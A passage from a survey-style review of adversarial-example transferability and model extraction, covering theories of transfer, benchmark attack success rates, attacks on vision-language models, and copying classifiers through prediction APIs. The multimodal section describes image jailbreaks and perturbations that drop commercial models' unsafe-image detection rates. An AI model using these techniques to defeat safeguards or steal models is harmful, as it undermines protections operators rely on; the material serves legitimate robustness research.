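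The most serious problem is the assumption of linearity, because a network's gradient changes along the path of the perturbation. Two models that agree at $x$ may therefore disagree at $x+\delta$.

The example also assumes this agreement without explaining it. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to perturbations aligning closely with the models' weight vectors. But *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that this does not hold for models trained on ImageNet. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) suggests that different models may have similar weights only on small data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. The linear example requires only slight agreement, but that still needs an explanation.

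### Shared adversarial subspaces

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues looked for a geometric cause in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). If many directions fool each model, two models are likely to have some in common. They estimated the number of such directions by counting how many perturbations at right angles to one another fool a model at a given input.

Suppose that a misclassification needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the loss increase that a full step along the gradient would produce. Any unit vector whose cosine with the gradient is at least $\alpha$ will then do. For vectors at right angles to one another, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so the largest possible number of them is

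$$k=\min\big\{\lfloor 1/\alpha^2\rfloor,\;d\big\}.$$

If a fifth of the maximum increase is enough, there are 25 such directions. A larger budget lowers $\alpha$ and adds directions, so it should also increase the overlap between models. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' observation that transfer rose steeply when they enlarged the same perturbations.

On MNIST, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 such directions for a fully connected network, of which 24.87 also fooled a second, deeper one. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the first network 99 per cent of the time and the second 89 per cent. For convolutional networks, they found 15.18 directions on the source and only 2.24 that transferred, although random combinations still fooled the second network 63 per cent of the time.

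They also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries are. For a pair of neural networks, the source model's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart. When the target model had been adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. A perturbation of length 5 goes well past both boundaries. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were close even in directions unrelated to any attack.

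A further experiment suggests that the data is one source of this overlap, which the measurements alone do not explain. Tramèr and colleagues trained models to tell 3s from 7s, then shifted each test digit by a Euclidean distance of 4 along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, a change they could compute without a substitute model.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
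|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The linear model's weights had a cosine of 0.55 with the direction between the averages. If two linear models both had this cosine and were otherwise unrelated, their alignment with each other would be about $0.55^2$, or 0.30. Learning the same task can therefore produce three times the alignment assumed in the linear example. The shift affected the convolutional network least, so the argument may apply less well to modern classifiers.

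The same team built a case in which transfer fails. Adversarial examples for the 3s and 7s at first transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7, so that the product of the two pixels identified the digit perfectly. Only the quadratic model could compute this product, so the two models learned different cues. As a result, adversarial examples no longer transferred between them, although both models were accurate and small changes still fooled each one.

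### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary data sets contain patterns that predict the correct class but that people don't notice, and that classifiers use them because training rewards accuracy from any source. For two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, they define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

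$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A *non-robust feature* is a pattern that helps predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Because the pattern is in the data, models trained on separate samples from the same source should learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses one should fool all of them.

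Their main experiment trained a classifier on images that looked mislabelled. The researchers chose a new class for each training image and perturbed the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier predicted that class. They then gave the image the new label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a fresh model on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

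| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new label determined by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labelled "cat", a model that learns the visible shape of a dog will classify real dogs as cats and score badly on the test. Accuracy of 43.7 per cent on ten classes means that the model learned something else from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

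To connect this result with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, and some may be better at picking up any faint pattern. The researchers also cite perturbations that Nakkiran constructed not to transfer, and a new model could learn nothing useful from these. This finding supports the link between transfer and real patterns in the data, but it also proves that some adversarial examples have another origin, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

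### Interference between features

More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the main cause of adversarial examples may be *superposition*. In superposition, a layer with $m$ neurons represents more than $m$ features by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can add many small, seemingly unrelated changes whose interference adds up in favour of the wrong class. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made the network more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced superposition.

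Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, apply the idea to transfer. Their basic network is linear. A matrix $W$ compresses the input, and the network scores class $c$ by comparing the compressed input with a vector $w_c$. The best Euclidean perturbation from class $j$ to class $k$ is

$$\delta\propto W^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

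If a second network has the same hidden features and class weights as the first, but rotated by $Q$, its perturbation is $W^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_k-w_j)$. This equals the first network's perturbation because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Two networks can therefore have very different weights but identical gradients with respect to the input, so dissimilar weights alone are not evidence that the gradients are misaligned.

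Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with seven classes, where the correct answer is the class with the most evidence for it. They trained networks with only two internal dimensions from different random starting weights, and compared 45 pairs of networks under each of three conditions. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the classes tended to be active in pairs, 33 per cent transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, nearly all the networks arranged them the same way and 98 per cent transferred.

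This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers changed the structure of the data and saw transfer change as a result, but it comes from a tiny network. For photographs, they showed that interference predicts which other classes' scores a perturbation will move, but did not measure transfer. The prediction was also best in heavily compressed networks. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions before the final scores, where the network's accuracy was only 58.7 per cent, and 0.16 with ten dimensions, where its accuracy was 89.3 per cent.

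### Where the explanations disagree

The relabelling experiment does not settle whether the cause lies in the data or in the way networks compress it. Gorton and Lewis accept the result but argue that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of genuinely useful features, which a new model can learn from. Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when their artificial network had one dimension per class, which shows that interference can be the whole cause. But their task was designed without hidden brittle patterns, so it cannot show whether such patterns matter in photographs.

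Adversarially trained substitutes provide a better test, because adversarial training discourages a model from using non-robust features. If transfer depended only on those features, such a model should make a poor substitute. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that adversarial examples made on robust classifiers instead transferred better than those made on ordinary ones. It attributes this to different models being more likely to share robust features. The result also fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that smooth substitutes work best. Under either explanation, shared non-robust features cannot be the only reason for transfer.

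The theories also differ on regularisation. In Demontis and colleagues' digit network, stronger weight decay, a common form of regularisation, reduced both the gradients and the errors under attack. Stevinson and colleagues warn that weight decay can create vulnerability by reducing the number of effective dimensions a network uses. In their CIFAR-10 networks, stronger weight decay cut the effective dimension from 29 to 6 and increased the correlation between interference and the pattern of the attack from 0.14 to 0.79. The two findings may be compatible, because that correlation describes how attacks work, not how often they succeed.

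*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared changes to an image with changes made directly to the activations of an image classifier's hidden layers. The changes to images could transfer to other models, but the changes to activations transferred little or not at all. This would be expected if models respond to the same patterns in the input but represent them in different internal coordinates. In Stevinson and colleagues' linear network, for example, rotating the internal coordinates doesn't affect the best change to the input, but an attacker would have to rotate a change to the activations to match.

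Which similarities matter may depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors of faked images and found that transfer depended strongly on the particular pair of models. A shared backbone, the main network on which a detector is built, mattered more than shared pretraining and training data for one attack, but less for another. The study did not measure gradients, so it does not show whether their alignment explains the difference.

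These explanations all concern averages over many inputs. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen target.

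## How often do transferred perturbations work on current models?

Researchers can't easily predict whether a particular adversarial example will transfer, but they can measure what fraction transfer in a large test. That fraction ranges from almost none to nearly all. It depends heavily on the size of the perturbation and on whether the attacker wants a specific wrong answer or any wrong answer.

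### First results on ImageNet

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran the first extensive test on ImageNet. They chose 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They perturbed each photograph to fool one network and then tested it on the other four. Untargeted examples fooled the other networks on 61 to 95 per cent of the photographs, depending on the pair, with an average of about 80 per cent. A similar design helped little, since examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as examples made on the other two ResNets did.

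These perturbations were large. The typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel was about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255, whereas the budget commonly used now limits it to 16. When Liu and colleagues kept the typical change below 2, the examples still fooled the network attacked directly but transferred poorly.

Targeted examples rarely transferred. The network they were made on always returned the chosen class, but the others returned it for at most 4 per cent of the photographs, and larger perturbations did not help. Liu and colleagues then made examples on four networks at once and tested them on the fifth. GoogLeNet returned the chosen class for 11 per cent of the photographs, VGG-16 for 24 per cent and the ResNets for 38 to 46 per cent. The ResNets were easier targets no doubt partly because the four substitutes always included the other two ResNets. Untargeted examples made on four networks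 fooled the fifth 94 to 100 per cent of the time, with a typical change of only 17.

The team also submitted targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the photograph to 57 per cent of the examples made on VGG-16 and 76 per cent of those made on four networks. It gave labels close to the chosen class to 2 and 18 per cent, respectively. The service used its own set of labels, so the researchers had to judge by eye what counted as close.

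For most photographs, the cosines between different networks' gradients were close to 0. This is compatible with the earlier linear example, in which perturbations could transfer on large pictures even when the alignment was only 0.1.

### How attacks avoid overfitting the substitute

Repeated gradient sign steps can overfit a perturbation to the substitute, as Wang and colleagues showed in their 2026 benchmark. Most later methods try to keep the benefit of repeated steps without the overfitting. The success rates in the next four paragraphs come from the same benchmark and, unless stated otherwise, are for untargeted examples made on ResNet-50 and tested on VGG-16. The plain iterated attack had a success rate of 36.5 per cent in this setting.

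*Momentum* replaces the current gradient with a running total of past ones:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_xJ(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_xJ(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how much the old gradients count, and the division stops a step with a large gradient from dominating the total. Bumps in the substitute's loss surface push the image in different directions at different steps, so their contributions tend to cancel, while a direction that keeps raising the loss builds up. Momentum increased the success rate to 57.9 per cent. Related methods average the gradient over random points near the current image for much the same reason. One of them, variance tuning, reached 70.8 per cent. Another, MEF, looks for points around which the loss stays high and reached 95.3 per cent. Earlier studies had disagreed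 about whether flat regions help perturbations transfer, and MEF's result is evidence that they do.

*Random input transformations* change the picture before each gradient calculation, and many methods average the gradients of several changed copies. A network that receives a resized or shifted picture is in effect a slightly different classifier, so the attacker gets many substitutes from one. Averaging gives little weight to perturbations that work only when they line up exactly with the substitute's filters. Random resizing and padding reached a success rate of 71.0 per cent. Cutting the picture into blocks, then shuffling and rotating them, reached 96.8 per cent, and OPS, which combines transformations with random perturbations, reached 98.8 per cent.

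An *ensemble* is a group of substitutes that the attacker fools together. For a target class $y^*$, Liu and colleagues minimised

$$-\log\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,F^{(i)}_{y^*}(x),\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1,$$

where $F^{(i)}_{y^*}$ is the probability that substitute $i$ gives to that class. A quirk of one network seldom helps with the others, so the attack has to find changes that several networks respond to. However, a high probability from one substitute can make up for a low one from another in this sum, and some of Liu and colleagues' own substitutes did not return the chosen class. Averaging the substitutes' losses instead makes each failure expensive. In the benchmark, four convolutional substitutes fooled four transformers (a newer kind of network) on an average of 54 per cent of pictures, compared with 23 per cent for the momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone. An attacker can also make variants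 of a single network by randomly switching off some of its units, but Wang and colleagues found that such variants differ too little to do as well.

Other methods *change the substitute or attack its features*. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Giving more weight to the gradient that flows through these connections raised the success rate from 57.9 to 73.2 per cent. Feature attacks disturb the intermediate values that matter most to the correct class, because different networks have more in common in these values than in their final scores. One feature attack, BFA, is designed to separate the features that only the substitute uses from those that other networks share, and it reached 94.1 per cent. DRA, which retrains the substitute so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class, reached 96.8 per cent and did better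 than any other method against an adversarially trained target.

The advantage of adversarially trained substitutes also held across the 36 convolutional networks and transformers in *Defense That Attacks*. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) apply a similar idea during the attack. At each step they adjust the substitute's weights to resist the current perturbation, so that only changes that work against the shifting substitute remain. They restore the original weights before the next batch of images. They also learn a good starting point for the perturbation. They report an average gain in success rate of 26.2 per cent across ten targets.

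### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred published attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 224 pixels a side, a budget of 16 per component and 10 steps for untargeted attacks, usually with ResNet-50 as the substitute. The targets were three other convolutional networks, five defences and four vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. The table shows the percentage of altered pictures that each of several targets misclassified. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and DiffPure is a defence that uses an image generator to clean the picture before classifying it.

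| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 | 15.8 |
| Ten steps | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 8.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 13.3 |
| MEF (flat regions) | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 44.3 |
| OPS (transformations) | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 | 88.9 |
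| BFA (features) | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 82.3 | 44.6 | 26.0 |
| DRA (retrained substitute) | 96.8 | 95.0 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 75.3 |

Simple attacks rarely transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer, but the best ones usually do. Wang and colleagues also tested attacks that use ViT, a transformer, as the substitute. One of these, ATT, fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 on 79.7 per cent of pictures and Swin, another transformer, on 81.6 per cent. Another attack, ATA, fooled VGG-16 on 87.0 per cent but Swin on only 8.4 per cent. Belonging to the same family as the substitute therefore doesn't reliably make a target easier to fool.

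The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, including those the target would have given for the unaltered picture, so the column for the adversarially trained target needs care. The plain ten-step attack almost never fooled ViT but scored 39.7 per cent against this target, and all 27 of the benchmark's gradient-based attacks scored between 39.7 and 49.7 per cent. Most of the plain attack's 39.7 per cent is probably ordinary error, since adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy. If so, MEF added only about 8 points beyond the plain attack's score, OPS about 21 and DRA about 31.

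*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports higher success rates against trained defences. A transformation attack using Inception v3 as its substitute succeeded 96.2, 93.3 and 89.7 per cent of the time against three "ensemble adversarially trained" networks. This training takes its adversarial examples from other, fixed models, so it protects less against an attacker who adapts. The same attack succeeded only 35.8 per cent of the time against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. OPS reached 36.0 per cent in that test but 69.4 per cent against randomised smoothing in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The first test limited every attack to 21 transformed copies and used a different substitute, and either difference could explain the gap.

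### Targeted attacks

The benchmark ran targeted attacks for 300 steps. The best, L2T, learns which transformations to combine as it runs. It made VGG-16 predict the chosen class on 80.5 per cent of pictures, Swin on 84.3 per cent and ViT on 41.5 per cent, far above the 4 per cent that Liu and colleagues saw with a single substitute. Wang and colleagues rank Everywhere Attack first among the transformation methods, but in their own results L2T averages 56.6 per cent across all the models and Everywhere Attack 41.3 per cent. L2T was also designed for untargeted attacks, so a method designed for targeted ones is not always better.

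Many targeted attacks still failed. Simple averaging over four convolutional substitutes made transformers output the chosen class on less than 1 per cent of pictures. Against the adversarially trained target, every method but OPS scored 0.3 per cent or less. Ordinary errors seldom produce the chosen class, so these figures measure that target's resistance more accurately than the untargeted 40 per cent. OPS scored 45.2 per cent against the same target but only 19.7 per cent against the undefended VGG-16. The higher score is odd enough that it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

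### Unfair comparisons

The benchmark also shows that newer attacks are often no better than older ones. Variance tuning averaged 52.7 per cent over all the models, and 10 of the 21 gradient-based methods listed after it did worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to researchers leaving strong earlier methods out of their comparisons. Some researchers also compared transformation attacks only with gradient-based ones, which are usually weaker.

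Other practices make published rates hard to compare. Some researchers test perturbed images with unrounded pixel values, although a real attacker normally has to save an image file, which rounds them. Older versions of the standard ResNet weights are easier to fool than the current ones. Many recent attacks compute several gradients per step, so part of their advantage may come from extra computing time. Wang and colleagues want researchers to report that time.

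The benchmark's averages have a similar weakness because they include the substitute, which nearly every attack fools. For ensemble attacks they include four substitutes, which inflates their averages relative to those of other attacks.

### Smaller budgets

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, object to the usual budget of 16 per component. A change that large can damage a picture so much that many classifiers make mistakes, even if they share no particular weakness. Random noise was far less effective than adversarial perturbations in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so general damage probably doesn't fully explain transfer. But an adversarial perturbation can hide more of what matters in a picture than noise of the same size.

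To limit the problem, Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend a budget of 4 for untargeted attacks and count only pictures that every model compared classifies correctly before the attack. When attacks had to produce a chosen class at this budget, most succeeded on nearly 0 per cent of pictures. They consider this test too strict for general use, but it shows how much targeted transfer depends on large perturbations. They also found that transfer can be weak between an ordinary and a robust network of the same architecture.

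However, even small perturbations transferred well between purifiers, which are defences that clean a picture before a classifier sees it, for example by blurring or compressing it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made perturbations that fooled a classifier behind one purifier and tried them on eight others. The average success rate was 80.4 per cent at a budget of 4. The attacker had full access to the classifier, which was the same behind every purifier, so an outsider would probably do worse. The shared classifier cannot fully explain the results, because perturbations made with weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones.

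### Multimodal models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and reply in text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* describes early attempts by Schaeffer and colleagues to attack them with image jailbreaks, pictures that lead a model to answer requests it should refuse. These jailbreaks seemingly did not transfer from one model to another. The paper's explanation is that such attacks, like changes to a classifier's activations, depend on one model's internal representation. In the paper's experiments, they did transfer when the models' representations were geometrically close.

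Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, set an easier goal and succeeded much more often. They altered each of 1,000 photographs so that a model would describe it as if it were a different photograph. The target model then described both the altered photograph and the one it was supposed to resemble, and the attack counted as a success if a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5. Two descriptions can pass this test while differing in many details, so the success rates are not comparable with those for targeted attacks on classifiers, which must produce one specific class out of 1,000.

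The substitutes were three public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and the attack made its perturbations without querying the targets. At a perturbation budget of 16, its average success rate was 77.1 per cent against ten commercial models from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with a range of 62.3 to 85.7 per cent. Against 14 other widely used models it averaged 81.7 per cent, though the rate for one of them was only 49.2 per cent.

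Nie and colleagues varied the conditions on six of the commercial models:

| Substitutes | Budget | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 16 | 82.2% |
| Three | 16 | 81.4% |
| One or two | 16 | 60.0 to 74.9% |
| Three | 12 | 67.3% |
| Three | 8 | 47.7% |

Adding a fourth substitute therefore barely raised the success rate, while halving the perturbation budget lowered it more than removing substitutes did. The results for the smaller budgets are whole percentages for every model, which suggests that each was measured on only about 100 images.

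The attack also reduced the same six models' accuracy on questions about pictures, from 60.7 to 16.1 per cent. Two newer commercial models' detection rates for unsafe pictures dropped from 76.3 to 9.1 per cent and from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent. Longer reasoning gave no reliable protection, and in one model it raised the attack's success rate from 64 to 70 per cent.

Nie and colleagues suggest that their attack transfers because it matches features in several late layers of CLIP rather than only the last. They found that some of these layers resembled layers in two openly available target models, which is consistent with the explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. The attacks' different goals probably matter too, since a jailbreak has to overcome a model's training to refuse, while a false description only requires the model to misidentify the scene.

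These are the attack designers' own figures, and nobody appears to have replicated them independently. Success also depended heavily on the method. Nie and colleagues ran six earlier attacks on the same ten commercial models, and the best had an average success rate of 65.5 per cent. Two of the six, both published as recently as 2025, averaged 2.1 and 0.6 per cent.

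## When can an attacker do without the target's training data?

Most published transfer rates for ImageNet classifiers come from substitutes that learned from the same collection of pictures as their targets. An outsider attacking a private classifier seldom has that advantage. Papers often claim that an attack needs no training data, but the claim can mean three things:

- The attacker has none of the *training examples*, but does have other inputs from the same source. Biggio and colleagues' attacker, who had 100 PDF files of their own, was in this position.
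- The attacker has no *in-distribution data*, that is, nothing from that source, but does have other natural inputs, such as public photographs of different things.
- The attacker has no *natural data* at all and sends the target noise or computer-generated inputs.

The digits that Papernot and colleagues drew by hand are close to in-distribution data because they show the same ten symbols, though they come from a different source. Many other published attacks use the target's original training data. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that a third did so.

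### Counting the possible queries

If an input has $d$ components and each can take $K$ values, there are $K^d$ possible inputs. An attacker who queried them all would have a perfect copy of the target, but Papernot and colleagues point out that this soon becomes impossible as $d$ grows, which is why an attacker would want data. The table gives the number of inputs for ten values per component and the time needed to query them all at ten queries a second, roughly the speed of Amazon's service in 2016.

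| Input dimension | Possible inputs | Time to query them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 seconds |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 32 years |
| 784 (a digit image) | $10^{784}$ | about $10^{775}$ years |

Real grey images have 256 values per pixel, which raises the last count to about $10^{1888}$. With two inputs, an attacker can cover the space with a grid and needs no data, as long as the target's answers don't change much between grid points. With 784 inputs, the attacker can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities and has to know which ones to query, and a few natural examples provide that knowledge.

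The count assumes, however, that the answer to one query says nothing about the answer to any other. Suppose the attacker knows that the target is one of $N$ possible functions. A label can take $k$ values, so in the worst case a query leaves at least $N/k$ candidates, and the attacker needs at least $\log N/\log k$ queries to identify the target. If every assignment of labels to inputs is possible, then $N=k^{K^d}$ and the minimum is $K^d$, the same as before. But if the target is a model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each, then $N$ is at most $2^{Pb}$ and this minimum is no more than

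$$\frac{Pb}{\log_2 k}.$$

For a two-class linear model of digit images, with 785 parameters of 32 bits, that is 25,120 queries instead of $10^{784}$.

This is only a lower bound, and some simple functions need far more queries. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture except one secret picture can be described with only $d$ numbers, but an attacker who sees only labels may have to try nearly all $K^d$ pictures to find the exception. A target with few parameters is therefore easy to copy only if the attacker can learn something about those parameters from whatever queries they happen to make. A later section discusses a theorem in which the training set is the target's only secret.

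### Solving for the parameters

Some targets reveal a great deal. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with binary logistic regression, which gives one of two classes the probability $p(x)=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$. Rearranging this gives

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=w\cdot x+\beta .$$

An attacker with score access knows the left side, so each query gives a linear equation in the $d$ weights and the constant $\beta$. With $d+1$ independent equations, the attacker can solve for the weights and $\beta$. The attacker could, for example, submit an all-black picture, for which the left side equals $\beta$, and then one picture per pixel with only that pixel white. Subtracting $\beta$ from the result for pixel $i$ leaves its weight $w_i$. For digit images this takes 785 queries, none of which looks like a digit.

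Tramèr and colleagues used random inputs instead, which almost always give independent equations. They needed 41 queries on average across data sets, and 113 at most. The copies gave the same class as the target on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. An attacker with such a copy also has the target's gradient, so the gradient alignment is 1 and a transferred perturbation works as well as one made with full access.

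The method extends to models with $c$ classes, which have $c(d+1)$ parameters. Each query returns $c$ probabilities, but the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker fits the parameters by gradient-based optimisation. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a ten-class model they had trained on Amazon's service, using digit images of only 64 pixels. With 650 queries, they produced a copy in 70 seconds that agreed with the target on every test.

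They also copied a neural network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters. The table shows how often the copy and the target chose the same class.

| Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement on test data | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The 108,200 queries that Papernot and colleagues contrasted with their own method were label queries. An attacker who can see scores needs far fewer. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that labels alone require up to 100 times as many queries as scores do for multiclass regressions and neural networks, though even that number is far from exponential in the number of inputs.

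Scores also let an attacker copy a decision tree, even though a tree has no equations to solve. The exact score often identifies which leaf of the tree an input has reached. The attack changes one feature at a time until the score changes, which reveals the threshold the tree uses, and then explores the leaves beyond it. Two trees on the BigML service took 1,150 and 4,013 queries to copy exactly. Trees were the hardest targets for substitutes trained on labels, so much of their resistance in those experiments came from the attacker's lack of scores.

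In one case, Tramèr and colleagues recovered training data from a model without having any at the start. The model used kernel logistic regression, an uncommon method that stores training examples and compares each new input with them. They treated the stored examples as unknowns, along with the model's other parameters. Starting from random vectors, they solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns and obtained recognisable images of the training digits.

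With equation solving, the number of queries grows roughly linearly with the number of parameters instead of exponentially with the number of input dimensions. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of attacks that copy models, reports that the method takes one to four queries per parameter. According to the survey, the attacker has to know the architecture, but the queries need not be real or meaningful inputs. ResNet-34, an image classifier of ordinary size, has about 21 million parameters, so copying it at the same rate would take 21 to 84 million queries. Even then the attacker might not succeed, because the fitted network can match the target's answers to those queries but not its behaviour on other inputs.

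### Copying only the part that matters

An attacker's copy of a large network usually needs to match the target only on natural pictures. These fill a tiny part of the input space, because a picture of random pixels practically never looks like a digit or a dog.

Queries outside the range of natural inputs help with some targets but not others. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier that has two inputs and a straight boundary, $y=\alpha x$. Natural inputs have $x$ between 20 and 80. If the same line continues outside this range, the attacker can find $\alpha$ from two points anywhere. If the boundary bends at 20 and 80, the attacker has to learn five parameters, which takes at least six points. With two more bends, there are nine parameters and the attacker needs at least ten points. The classifier behaves identically on natural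 inputs in all three cases. The attacker needs the extra points because they don't know which stretch of the boundary applies to natural inputs.

Shafran and colleagues also tried to measure how rarely random queries resemble natural inputs. They counted a query as natural if the target gave some class a probability above 90 per cent. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they report a share of 0.00001 per cent, but only after they had made the classifier less confident by halving its raw scores before converting them to probabilities. For the unmodified classifier, the share was 59 per cent. Far fewer than 59 per cent of random-pixel images resemble photographs, so confidence is a poor test of naturalness, and neither figure measures how much of the input space natural images fill.

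Fooling the target is easier than copying it, because the attacker only needs a gradient that points roughly the right way near the input they want to change. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the substitute's and the target's gradients over 10,000 test digits. The signs matched more often than chance mainly at pixels near the centre of the image, where the digits are, and the matching grew stronger as the substitute's training went on. A statistical test ruled out chance for all nine substitutes. But the test statistic did not predict the transfer rate, since it was lowest for the substitute whose examples transferred best.

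As with the traffic-sign substitutes, a copy's accuracy is a poor guide to its transfer rate. Oliynyk and colleagues, Shafran and colleagues and most other researchers who copy models without in-distribution data measure the copy's accuracy, its agreement with the target, or both, because they worry about model theft rather than adversarial examples. Their results show how well an attacker can learn the task, but are weaker evidence of how often the attacker could then fool the target.

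High agreement can also arise without much copying. If the target is right on a share $a$ of the test inputs and the copy is right on a share $b$, they agree on at least $a+b-1$ of them. Two classifiers that are each 95 per cent accurate therefore agree on at least 90 per cent of the inputs, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs.

### Noise and unrelated pictures

Papernot and colleagues could not train a working substitute on Gaussian noise, and suggested that noise is too unlike real inputs. Later results show that whether noise works depends on the target. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) trained copies of two classifiers on the probabilities those classifiers returned for various kinds of picture. One target classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 95.5 per cent accuracy, and the other read digits in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs,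 with 96.2 per cent accuracy. Each copy learned from at most 50,000 different pictures. The table gives the copies' accuracy on the target's own task.

| Pictures sent to the target | Copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier | Copy of the SVHN classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own data set | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| The target's own data set, five of ten classes | not tested | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other things) | 93.5% | not tested |
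| CIFAR-10 | see first row | 96.0% |
| SVHN | 66.6% | see first row |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

A copy trained on the target's outputs for noise classified photographs with 10 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. With house numbers, the same method produced a copy that did fairly well. Truong and colleagues suggest that recognizing digits is a simpler task, which a network can learn even from its target's outputs for noise.

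Noise failed for Papernot and colleagues, whose targets also classified digits, probably partly because they used only labels. A classifier may give the same label to nearly every noisy picture while its probabilities still vary. An experiment by Shafran and colleagues supports this explanation. The attacker had 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's training pictures and filled the rest of the query budget with noise. The resulting copy was 26.43 per cent accurate when built from labels and 47.24 per cent accurate when built from probabilities. The budget may also have mattered, since 50,000 queries is several times what Papernot and colleagues usually used.

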